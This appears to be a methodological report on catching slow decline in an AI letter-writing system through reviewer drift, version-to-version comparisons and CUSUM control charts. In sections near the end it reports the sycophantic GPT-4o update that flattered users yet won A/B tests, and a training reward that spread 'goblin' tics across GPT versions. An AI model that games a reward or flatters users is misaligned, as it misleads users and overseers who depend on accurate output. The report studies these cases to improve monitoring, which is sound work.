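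In the latest version of the study, the average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a 0-to-10 scale (P = 0.121). A change at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight even if the researchers' standards had not moved. The first version reported a rise of 0.61 points (P = 0.005) among 57 researchers, after Zhang and colleagues excluded three others as outliers. The latest version includes everyone and also reports results under seven rules for screening out unusual participants. Those rules give rises between 0.31 and 0.48, only one of which is statistically significant. A result that depends this much on a few people is weak evidence that standards moved in one direction.

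The evidence for plain inconsistency is stronger. Test-retest reliability was about 0.59, where 1 would mean the researchers gave exactly the same scores again. One researcher's score for the idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could confidently tell the change from noise.

Another 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both sessions, and their ratings rose by only 0.13 points, well within chance. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the survey does not raise scores. It also counts somewhat against drift in reviewers' standards, because these researchers' standard barely moved between sessions, and each of them rated seven times as many ideas.

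In the study's best-known result, the AI appeared to improve. Between sessions, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI judge to match the researchers' first ratings, then used it to choose six ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100. The ideas in the second session scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, which most developers would have reported as progress. But the score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, even though the idea had not changed. Subtracting each researcher's own change on the repeated idea turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

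That interval is consistent with a real improvement of 0.4 points, but also with a real decline. The correction is noisy because it relies on one idea per researcher. The change in a single person's score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the average over 63 people has a standard error of about 0.28, nearly as large as the 0.29-point gain itself. The gain is therefore not evidence of progress, though the tuning may still have worked.

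### Criteria that form during grading

Zhang and colleagues found no significant change over those weeks in how much weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. Other people have changed their criteria in under an hour, apparently because they started without fully formed ones.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this change in standards *criteria drift*. They watched nine software practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks of AI output. The practitioners graded a language model's attempts to pick out names from 100 tweets, while the tool suggested criteria and looked for checks that agreed with their grades. They needed criteria to grade the answers, but worked out what those criteria were as they graded. Some added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and others reinterpreted criteria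 they already had. One participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

More worryingly, two of the nine participants wanted to loosen a rule after seeing how often the model broke it. They had started by failing any answer in which the model extracted something other than a proper noun, but then wanted to require only that *most* items be proper nouns. This moved their standard toward what the model could do. The original rule may have been needlessly strict, and two people in one session are weak evidence. Still, a reviewer whose standard fell along with quality would behave the same way.

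Later designers have mostly treated criteria drift as something to support. In *iRULER* (2026), people applied their own scoring rules to samples of writing and fixed the rules as they found flaws. Users of the scoring tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) added criteria after reading individual cases. For example, one user who was scoring medical cases for severity added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more dangerous for children. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes a tool that helps instructors check AI-written feedback on programming, and lists the evolution of criteria as one of the tool's design goals. Revising criteria makes sense while building a scoring system, but each revision between March and September makes the scores from those months harder to compare. A written revision at least has a date, while a reviewer who silently changes "every" to "most" leaves no record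 of the change.

Reviewers can change what they reward over the years even while their overall scores look normal. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, studied 32,638 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. Long general-purpose words became much more common in the abstracts after 2023, when AI made elaborate prose easy to produce. To separate changes in the reviewers from changes in the papers, Zheng compared human scores with machine scores for papers from all eight years. One family of models produced all the machine scores in early 2025 using a single prompt, so every year's papers were judged by the same standard.

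At first, human reviewers scored a paper 0.142 standard deviations higher when its abstract had one standard deviation more of this vocabulary. By 2025 that advantage had disappeared (−0.015), while in the machine's scores it barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. Reviewers seem to have stopped treating fancy words as a sign of care once anyone could produce them. The reviewers were judging papers, many of them written without AI, and Zheng measured only the abstracts while the machine read whole papers. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely too much on Arena's steady ranking. A reviewer who starts giving less weight to elaborate wording will sometimes change which of two letters they prefer, so relative verdicts can drift too.

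Reviewers' standards do not always move. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled sentences from research papers and, without knowing it, saw 80 of the sentences twice. The second time, one person added the label "annoying" to three sentences and removed it from four. The other added it to two and removed it from none. Neither person's changes show a clear shift in one direction, although the second person used the label more often in a batch done on a later day.

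### Whether reviewers soften when output gets worse

Arena's voters became harsher while AI was improving. The greater risk for the benefits office is that reviewers become more lenient while its letters get worse. Adaptation-level theory predicts both shifts, but there is much less evidence for the second.

The closest field data come from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents, submitting 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of each reviewer's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Reviewers also wrote about a fifth fewer comments per review. Meanwhile, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

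Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit, with reviewers who have approved many harmless changes no longer looking closely. Their main evidence is that reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would have the same effect, since it contains fewer faults to comment on, and the companies behind the agents updated them during the study. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality. They did find that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which suggests that improvements in the agents are not the full explanation. However, the effects of experience and time are hard to separate, because each reviewer gains experience as the months pass.

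If the agents were improving, as seems likely, these reviewers became more lenient under the same conditions in which Arena's voters became harsher. That would be hard to reconcile with any theory in which the trend in quality alone determines which way standards move. But the two groups had different jobs. Arena voters answer out of curiosity, whereas reviewers with long queues save time by approving. Ratings can also inflate where no AI is involved. Chen and colleagues cite an online labor market where average feedback scores rose sharply with no matching rise in quality.

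In several experiments, researchers suddenly made an AI worse while people were using it and measured whether they followed its advice. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers silently replaced a helpful assistant with one that gave wrong answers. People who had not watched the relevant part of the video mostly accepted the wrong answers, and their accuracy fell to about 20 percent. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), people made good moves about 70 percent of the time with a reliable AI, 21 percent just after it deteriorated and 33 percent a few trials later, so they learned only partly and slowly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people can match their reliance to a model's accuracy over a few rounds if someone tells them the right answers, but the benefits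 office's reviewers seldom get that help. These studies make it plausible that people would miss a slow decline, but they don't show that people's standards change, since a person can accept a wrong answer without lowering their standards.

A limited search of research preprints found no experiment that exposed reviewers to slowly declining AI output and then measured their standard on unchanged items. Related research gives reasons to expect that standards would loosen or that they would tighten. The blue-dot experiments suggest that reviewers would excuse more as faults become common. But Chen and colleagues note earlier research in which quality below expectations affected satisfaction more than quality above them. Disappointed reviewers might become suspicious and start marking down letters they would once have passed.

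If people bring much of their standard from outside, as Arena's newcomers suggest, reviewers in the benefits office will compare its letters partly with the better AI they use at home. Suppose the office's letters lose 0.02 points a week while outside AI gains 0.04. If the office's letters make up two thirds of the reviewers' reference point, the two influences cancel (2/3 × 0.02 = 1/3 × 0.04), the standard doesn't move, and the scores show the full decline. If the letters make up more than two thirds, the reviewers become more lenient and their scores understate the decline. If they make up less, the reviewers become stricter and their scores overstate it. Reviewers who rarely use any other AI would be most likely to miss the decline.

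Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle most of this question. It would expose people to stronger or weaker AI on matched tasks, then have them all rate the same saved answers. A version for studying slow decline would randomly assign reviewers to three groups, whose letters would get gradually worse, stay the same or get gradually better. Every reviewer would score a set of saved letters at the start and again at the end, when they would be mixed in with the rest.

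Comparing the groups would be most informative, because boredom, practice and exposure to AI outside the study would affect all three about equally. If reviewers adapt to what they read, the group with declining letters should score the saved letters higher than the steady group does, and the group with improving letters should score them lower. Some of the saved letters should contain planted faults, such as a missing deadline. Reviewers who mark the fault but still pass the letter have changed their threshold, while those who overlook it have stopped reading closely. Asking reviewers which of two saved letters is better would test whether their relative judgments stay stable, and having them rescore the letters a month later would show whether the shift lasts.

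Such an experiment can be small if each reviewer scores enough saved letters. If reviewers are as inconsistent as the scientists at Duke, an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two groups would require about 315 reviewers per group scoring one letter each. If each reviewer scored ten letters, about 32 per group would be enough, or somewhat more if a reviewer's mood that day affected all ten scores.

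## Comparing each version only with the one before it

Asking reviewers which of two letters is better removes most of the problem of a moving standard. A reviewer who has become half a point more lenient adds that half point to both letters, so the difference between their scores stays the same: (Q_new + L) − (Q_old + L) = Q_new − Q_old. Arena's votes from 2024 are consistent with this, as choices between unchanged models held steady while absolute verdicts became harsher.

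When a new version of the letter-writing AI arrives, the obvious comparison is with the version the benefits office already uses. But if the office makes only this comparison each time, it never checks its current system against anything more than one version old, so small losses can add up.

### Differences too small to notice

Theories of preference usually assume that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) drops this assumption. Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010) reproduces Luce's example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, the first with one cube's worth of sugar and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person can't tell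 any cup from the next, but still prefers the first to the last.

Luce called this kind of ordering a *semiorder*. For a finite set of options, it means that each option x has a value u(x), and that there is a fixed threshold δ such that

a person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Suppose the office gets a new version every five weeks, and each one is 0.1 points less accurate than the last, the same decline of 0.02 points a week as before. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.3 notices no difference between consecutive versions, or even between versions three steps apart. The fourth successor is 0.4 points less accurate than the original, but the reviewer would notice this only if someone put the two side by side.

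A sharp threshold is a simplification, because people usually detect a small difference slightly more often than chance. Many comparisons could therefore still reveal a loss of 0.1, but it is easily missed if the new version is also better at something more visible.

### A rule that favors every new version

Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) added a second criterion to Luce's threshold. Under a *lexicographic semiorder*, a person first compares two options on the most important attribute. If they differ by more than the threshold, the person picks the better one, and otherwise compares them on the next attribute. Tversky's example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but, because the test is unreliable, reasonably treats candidates within three IQ points of each other as equally bright and picks the more experienced one.

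Now suppose a reviewer notices a difference in accuracy only when it exceeds 0.3 points, and otherwise picks the more fluent text. Each version is 0.1 points less accurate and 0.05 points more fluent than the one before it.

| Version | Accuracy | Fluency | Against its predecessor | Against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0 | 7.00 | | |
| 1st successor | 6.9 | 7.05 | Wins on fluency | Wins on fluency |
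| 3rd successor | 6.7 | 7.15 | Wins on fluency | Wins on fluency |
| 4th successor | 6.6 | 7.20 | Wins on fluency | Loses on accuracy |
| 10th successor | 6.0 | 7.50 | Wins on fluency | Loses on accuracy |

Each version beats the one before it, so the office's records would show ten improvements in a row, even though the original scores one point higher on accuracy than the tenth successor.

The order of comparison also affects which version wins. An office that works forward from the original, always keeping the winner, ends up with the tenth successor. If it starts with the tenth and works backward, the tenth beats the three versions before it and then loses to the sixth. The sixth loses to the second, which beats both the first and the original. The second is 0.8 points more accurate than the tenth, although the reviewer, the rule and the texts are the same in both cases.

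Tversky noted that people seldom discover such circles in ordinary life. Someone who has chosen y over x and then z over y is usually committed to z, and x may no longer be available. The same is often true of software, where a new version replaces the old one.

### How often people choose this way

Tversky tested the rule with gambles. Each card showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. The five gambles ran from $5.00 with a 7 in 24 chance to $4.00 with an 11 in 24 chance. Tversky started with 18 Harvard students, picked eight who had shown signs of the pattern, and had them choose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight made circular choices. One student chose each gamble over the next at least 75 percent of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15 percent of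 the time.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants. None realized that their choices were circular, and a few denied it and asked to see the record.

These results show that some people choose in circles when an experimenter arranges the options to elicit this. Researchers disagree about how common it is elsewhere. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence was lacking. Birnbaum (2010) found that most people combine attributes instead of considering them one at a time, and that very few showed the circles that one version of the rule predicts. So a reviewer who follows the strict rule is probably unusual.

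A reviewer who takes every difference into account can also prefer each new version to the one before it, yet prefer the original to the last. Tversky studied a model in which people compare two options attribute by attribute, then add up the advantages and disadvantages. With three or more attributes, their choices are sure to be consistent only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. With two, differences can count disproportionately, but both attributes must follow the same curve, apart from a change of units. Suppose a reviewer hardly minds small errors but minds large ones a lot, so that a gap in accuracy counts as its square, while a gap in fluency counts as it is. If each version gains 0.05 in fluency and loses 0.1 in accuracy, the reviewer weighs a gain of 0.05 against a loss of 0.01 and prefers the new version. After ten steps, the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 1.0, so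 the reviewer prefers the original. Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers of AI text weigh errors like this.

Larger differences are easier to notice. When Tversky doubled the differences in probability between neighboring gambles, the number of students showing the pattern fell from 13 of 36 to 6. By the same logic, an office that compares every third version with the one three versions earlier is more likely to notice a loss.

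### What ten small wins predict

Rating systems can estimate how the tenth successor would do against the original without comparing the two directly. Chatbot Arena's leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one score, *s*. The log-odds that model i beats model j are s(i) − s(j), so odds multiply along a chain. A version that beats its predecessor 55 percent of the time has odds of 55 to 45. If ten successive versions each have that edge, the tenth has odds of (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, against the original, which is an 88 percent chance of winning.

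That figure is only a prediction. It holds if one score per version is enough to describe the reviewers' choices, and it can fail badly if they use a threshold. Suppose reviewers compare pairs of letters about the same case. The accuracy gap between two such letters varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the newer version's letter is always the more fluent. The newer letter then wins unless it is more than 0.3 points less accurate. For versions *n* steps apart, that happens with probability

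P(newer wins) = Φ((0.3 − 0.1n) / 1.6),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Steps apart | Newer version's win rate predicted from the chain | Newer version's win rate with threshold reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 45% |
| 10 | 88% | 33% |

The first row is the same in both columns, so an office that compares each version only with the one before it can't tell which column describes its reviewers. Comparing the original directly with the tenth successor would easily show which one does.

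Real votes also depart from the chain rule, though much less. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that, between versions of one model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the scores implied. For example, the scores gave yi-large-preview a 55 percent chance against yi-large, but it won 65 percent of their 229 decisive votes. One explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters judge them on those details alone. If voters compared the tenth successor with the original the way they compare unrelated models, the 88 percent would shrink to about 81, which is still a lead. Correcting for the effect also left the order of the leaderboard almost unchanged.

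In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) looked for circular preferences in 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 models. About 4.2 percent of the pattern in the votes was circular, meaning no single set of scores could reproduce it. The amount expected from chance was 2.5 percent (p = 0.008). Even this small excess may come from pooling different voters and questions.

A complete reversal like the one in the worked example is therefore probably rare in ordinary Arena votes, but this is limited reassurance. Bakshi and colleagues had only 17 pairs of versions, so their data contain few long chains. Votes also don't reflect errors that voters miss. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", and both produce votes near 50–50. A wrong appeal deadline in a well-written letter is hidden in this sense, because the reviewer has to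 look up the case to find it.

Replacing the reviewers with an AI judge would not guarantee consistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that, for every language model and dataset tested, the model's preferences differed significantly from what a single ranking plus random noise would produce. The datasets included moral dilemmas, so the inconsistency may be larger or smaller for letters.

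### Goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that grew over several versions of ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but did not consider the increases especially alarming.

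Users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that most of the goblins appeared in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Those responses made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The cause was a reward used in training to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favor answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same task. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of its answers then became examples for later training,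 which strengthened the habit.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees who tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, published in The Decoder, quotes the instruction's opening: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

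A single "little goblin" does no harm, as OpenAI points out, and no failing test drew attention to the habit. The case shows that a trait can spread across versions while each example of it seems fine. Counting something specific, such as a word, helps reveal this because the count doesn't depend on anyone's standard.

The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about comparing neighboring versions. OpenAI's first count was a comparison with the recent past, and it detected the rise, but the company judged the rise too small to worry about. Its account reports no side-by-side votes between versions, so we can't tell whether people preferred each version to the one before it, or whether they would have picked an older one over GPT-5.4.

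### The flattering GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was an abrupt change rather than slow drift, but it is relevant because OpenAI compared the new version with the old one before launch, and the new one did better.

Before an update, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of questions, called offline evaluations, and has experts spend time talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". It also runs A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version, and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they use the product. This time the offline evaluations generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The only contrary sign was that some expert testers felt uneasy about it. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results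 than to the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

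So a new version can win a comparison with its predecessor because it is better at something people enjoy, even if it is worse in a way that matters more. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the first step of the worked example. The case provides no evidence that small losses add up over a chain of versions, since a single update caused the harm. Adding older versions to the A/B test would probably not have helped, because users who liked being flattered might well have preferred the new model to all of them. A test for sycophancy would have been more useful, and OpenAI added one to its launch process afterward.

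### Keeping old versions in the comparison

Medical researchers use the term *bio-creep* for losses that build up when each new treatment is compared only with the current one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most a set margin worse than the current one. If a slightly worse treatment passes and becomes the standard for the next trial, treatments can deteriorate from one generation to the next. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins in 174 trials. If 69 percent of new treatments are worse than the old ones, as they assumed, a treatment that passed the median trial would still have a 56 percent chance of being worse.

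Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for updates to medical AI. They scored each version on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), with a margin of 5 percentage points. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measures switched with each update, so both fell by 1.25 points every two updates. A policy that tested each update only against the last approved version kept approving them, and the system became significantly worse on both measures. Policies that tested each update against every version approved so far kept the decline under control.

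The benefits office should compare each update with at least two old versions, the original and the best one since. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, updates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and better. The policy that compared them only with the first version did worst, because an update could lose much of what the system had gained and still pass.

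An office that requires a new version to clearly beat several old ones will sometimes reject a real improvement. In that second simulation, comparing only with the last approved version gave the best average performance, because the policies that checked every earlier version also required stronger evidence for approval.

The main drawback is the time reviewers need. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes are enough to measure a win rate to within about 3 points. Over ten updates, comparing only neighbors takes 2,600 votes, adding the original to every round brings this to 4,940, and comparing every pair takes 14,300. Each vote requires reading two letters, so 260 votes take 520 readings, slightly more than the 500 letters the office's reviewers score in five weeks. Even one comparison per version would take up all their time. The office could save effort by bringing in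 the original only at every third version. By then, the chain would imply a 65 percent win rate against the original, while the threshold reviewers in the example would give 50 percent. With 260 votes per comparison, that 15-point gap would probably show up.

The office also needs the old version, or at least its letters. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within about a day because it still had the model, but a customer who rents a model loses access when the vendor retires it. Saved letters are a partial substitute, since the new version can write letters for the same cases and reviewers can compare the two sets. But if the benefit rules have changed since then, an old letter may state an amount or a deadline that is now wrong, and reviewers will prefer the new one for a reason unrelated to how well the old system wrote.

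## How CUSUM and other control charts catch slow drift

Comparing each new version with several old ones takes more reading than the benefits office has time for. A control chart needs no extra reading, because it uses the weekly averages the office already has. It compares each week's average with a fixed target instead of with the previous week's average. For now, we assume the reviewers' standard never moves, so L(t) is zero and any lasting change in the scores comes from a change in the letters.

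### Setting up and monitoring

Statisticians divide the use of a control chart into two phases. In Phase I, the setup phase, the office collects scores from a period when the letters were good, looks for weeks whose scores had an unusual cause, and estimates the mean and the ordinary week-to-week variation. In Phase II, the monitoring phase, it compares each new weekly mean with limits based on those estimates and keeps the limits fixed.

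*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) explains that the target in quality control is either a chosen value or the mean from Phase I. Machine-learning software more often keeps recalculating the target from past data, which can hide slow drift. The office's target is 7, and sigma is still 0.2 points.

### Shewhart's three-sigma chart

Walter Shewhart devised the first control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. The chart has a line at the target and a limit three sigma away on each side, so the office's limits are 6.4 and 7.6. It signals when one weekly mean falls outside these limits. If nothing has changed and the means follow a bell curve, it signals in 0.27 percent of weeks.

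The usual measure of a chart is its *average run length*, the mean number of batches before it signals. This should be long when nothing has changed, because every signal is then a false alarm, and short after a real change. For the Shewhart chart, it is 1/0.0027 when nothing has changed, or about 370 weeks (seven years). Suppose quality drops overnight by one sigma, from 7 to 6.8. The lower limit is now only two sigma below the true mean, so a weekly mean falls below it 2.3 percent of the time, and the office would wait 44 weeks on average for a signal. After a drop of a quarter of a sigma, it would wait 281 weeks.

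Shewhart charts detect medium and large shifts quickly but are insensitive to small ones, as *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) notes. This is because each decision is based on the current week alone, without using earlier weeks' results, according to *SPC slides 7*, from a University of the Aegean course. Suppose the office's mean was 6.75 for ten weeks in a row. No week would cross the limit, but if quality were still 7, the chance of ten consecutive means at or below 6.75 would be about one in six billion.

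*Runs rules* partly fix this problem by also signaling on patterns such as four weeks out of five well below target. However, each added rule causes more false alarms unless the office widens the limits.

### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a more thorough remedy, adding up the deviations from the target. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives an example with a target of 50, where the mean rises at the eighth observation. The running total of deviations stays close to zero for the first seven observations and then climbs, reaching 70 by the fifteenth. It climbs because a lasting change keeps pushing the total in the same direction, while noise largely cancels out.

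A plain running total has no limit that would tell the office when to act. Page's chart, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, supplies one. To detect a fall, the office computes each week

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + target − score(t) − K)

and the chart signals when S(t) exceeds H. The usual settings are K = 0.5 sigma and H = 5 sigma. For the office these are 0.1 and 1.0 points, so each week it adds 6.9 minus the score and waits for the sum to pass 1.0.

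Suppose the first three weekly means are 6.8, 7.1 and 6.7, and S starts at zero. The first week adds 0.1. The second would take S to −0.1, so S goes back to zero. The third adds 0.2.

K is an allowance that the office subtracts every week. Without it, S would wander even if the letters' quality never changed, and would eventually cross any limit. With it, S tends to fall when quality is at the target and rise only when quality is more than 0.1 points below the target. A higher H requires more evidence before an alarm, so it gives fewer false alarms but slower detection.

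The reset at zero prevents good weeks from building up a negative sum that would delay detection of a later decline. At the target, each week adds −0.1 on average, so without the reset the sum would be about −2.0 after 20 normal weeks. A decline would then have to raise the sum by two points to bring it back to zero. With the reset, the chart detects a decline almost as quickly after two good years as after two good weeks.

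### Average run lengths for a sudden change

The run lengths in the next table assume that quality changes abruptly and then stays at its new level. The CUSUM figures come from *XCHART Statement*, a chapter of a manual for the statistical software SAS. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a blog post about another statistics program, compares the Shewhart figures with the usual CUSUM. A two-sided chart tests for both rises and falls.

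| Change in quality | Shewhart, two-sided | CUSUM, K = 0.5, H = 5, two-sided | CUSUM, K = 0.5, H = 5, falls only | CUSUM, K = 0.25, H = 8, falls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 931 | 737 |
| 0.25 sigma (0.05 points) | 281 | 139 | 142 | 84 |
| 0.5 sigma (0.1 points) | 155 | 38 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 sigma (0.2 points) | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 2 sigma (0.4 points) | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
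| 3 sigma (0.6 points) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The standard CUSUM detects a one-sigma drop in about ten weeks, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart, and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for changes larger than about 2.5 sigma. An office that also worries about sudden breaks can run both charts on the same scores, but it will get somewhat more false alarms.

A two-sided CUSUM uses two sums, one to detect falls and one to detect rises. Each gives a false alarm every 931 weeks on average, so together they give one about every 465 weeks. Because false alarms come at nearly random times, each sum still has about a 5 percent chance of giving one in the first year.

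The standard CUSUM still takes 142 weeks, or nearly three years, to detect a drop of 0.25 sigma. Because that drop is smaller than K, S keeps tending back toward zero and crosses the limit only after a chance run of low values. Lowering K to 0.25 sigma and raising H to 8 shortens the wait to 84 weeks, but makes the chart slightly slower to detect drops of one sigma or more.

The same row of the table shows the effect of a careless setting-up phase. If the office estimates its target from 16 weeks of scores, the estimate has a standard error of 0.05 points, or a quarter of a sigma. If the estimate is 0.05 points too high, letters that never change will look as if they have lost 0.05 points, and the office will get a false alarm every 142 weeks instead of every 931. If it is too low by the same amount, the chart will understate any real decline. A longer setting-up phase reduces this error,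 but only if the letters don't drift during it.

When the office has just installed an update and suspects trouble, it can start S at half of H instead of zero, which is called a head start. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2025), a software manual that reproduces many published run lengths, gives figures for a two-sided CUSUM with K = 0.5 and H = 4. The head start cuts the time to find a one-sigma shift that is present from the first week from 8.4 batches to 5.3, but false alarms come every 149 batches instead of every 168.

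Statisticians have proposed many elaborate versions of the CUSUM, but not all of them help. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) repeated a comparison of the ordinary CUSUM with versions that add runs rules, using 100 million simulated runs. After correcting the alarm limits, it found that an ordinary CUSUM with K = 0.4933 beat all of them. It also found no convincing reason to abandon K = 0.5.

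### The likelihood ratio behind the sum

Page's formula looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows from a standard way of weighing evidence. Suppose that weekly scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that quality is either still at the target μ or has dropped to μ − δ. The *likelihood ratio* of a score x is how many times more probable that score is after the drop than before it. For two bell curves of equal width, its logarithm is

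log ratio = (δ/σ²) × (μ − x − δ/2).

Each week, CUSUM adds the second bracket, with K = δ/2, so K should be half the drop the office most wants to catch. The usual K of 0.5 sigma suits a drop of one sigma.

With that setting, S measured in sigma units is a log likelihood ratio. A weekly mean of 6.7 adds one unit because it is about 2.7 times as probable if quality has dropped to 6.8 as if quality is still 7. A mean of 6.9, halfway between 6.8 and 7, adds nothing. H = 5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e⁵, or about 148.

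Because of the reset, the chart can detect a drop even though the office doesn't know when it began. Likelihood ratios from independent weeks multiply, so their logarithms add. For each possible starting week, one could add up the log ratios from then until now. S(t) is the largest of these totals, or zero if none is positive. When S returns to zero, the scores up to that point favor "no change" whichever starting week one picks, so later calculations can leave them out. The chart then in effect begins a new *sequential probability ratio test*, Abraham Wald's procedure for collecting data only until the evidence is strong enough.

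CUSUM is also the best possible chart in one precise sense. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a chart by its worst case. Let T be the week of the signal and let the change come just after week ν. The measure is

the largest value of E[(T − ν)⁺ | scores up to week ν],

where (T − ν)⁺ is the delay, counted as zero if the chart signals before the change. The maximum covers every possible date of change and every possible run of earlier scores. Lorden showed that, among all charts whose average time to a false alarm is at least some chosen number, CUSUM comes close to the smallest worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it achieves the smallest delay exactly, for any chosen number.

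The theorem applies only when the scores are independent, the change is sudden and lasting, and the office knows the distribution of scores before and after it. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, point out that the result holds if the real shift is the size the chart was designed for. They studied changes that build up or fade before settling at a steady level. Once false alarms are rare enough, a *generalized likelihood ratio* chart, which estimates the size of the change from the data, detects changes of every size faster than CUSUM does, except the size the CUSUM was tuned for. In their simulations, with a false alarm about every 870 batches, CUSUM was still sometimes faster.

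A slow decline violates the theorem's condition that the change be sudden. The letters are 0.02 points below target in the first week and reach 0.2 points below in the tenth, so no single δ describes the shift. CUSUM may still work well on such a decline, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### The benefits office week by week

True quality after *t* weeks is 7 − 0.02*t*. Without noise, week *t* adds 6.9 − (7 − 0.02*t*), or 0.02*t* − 0.1, to the sum.

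| Week | True quality | Added that week | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.98 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.90 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 6.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 6.84 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 6.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 6.76 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 14 | 6.72 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 6.70 | 0.20 | 1.10, signal |

For the first five weeks, the decline is within the allowance and nothing accumulates. After that, each week adds more to the sum than the week before, and the sum passes 1.0 in week 15. On a Shewhart chart without noise, quality would not reach the limit of 6.4 until week 30. The number of letters in 100 that score below 5 rises from 16 at the start to about 20 by week 15 and 24 by week 30.

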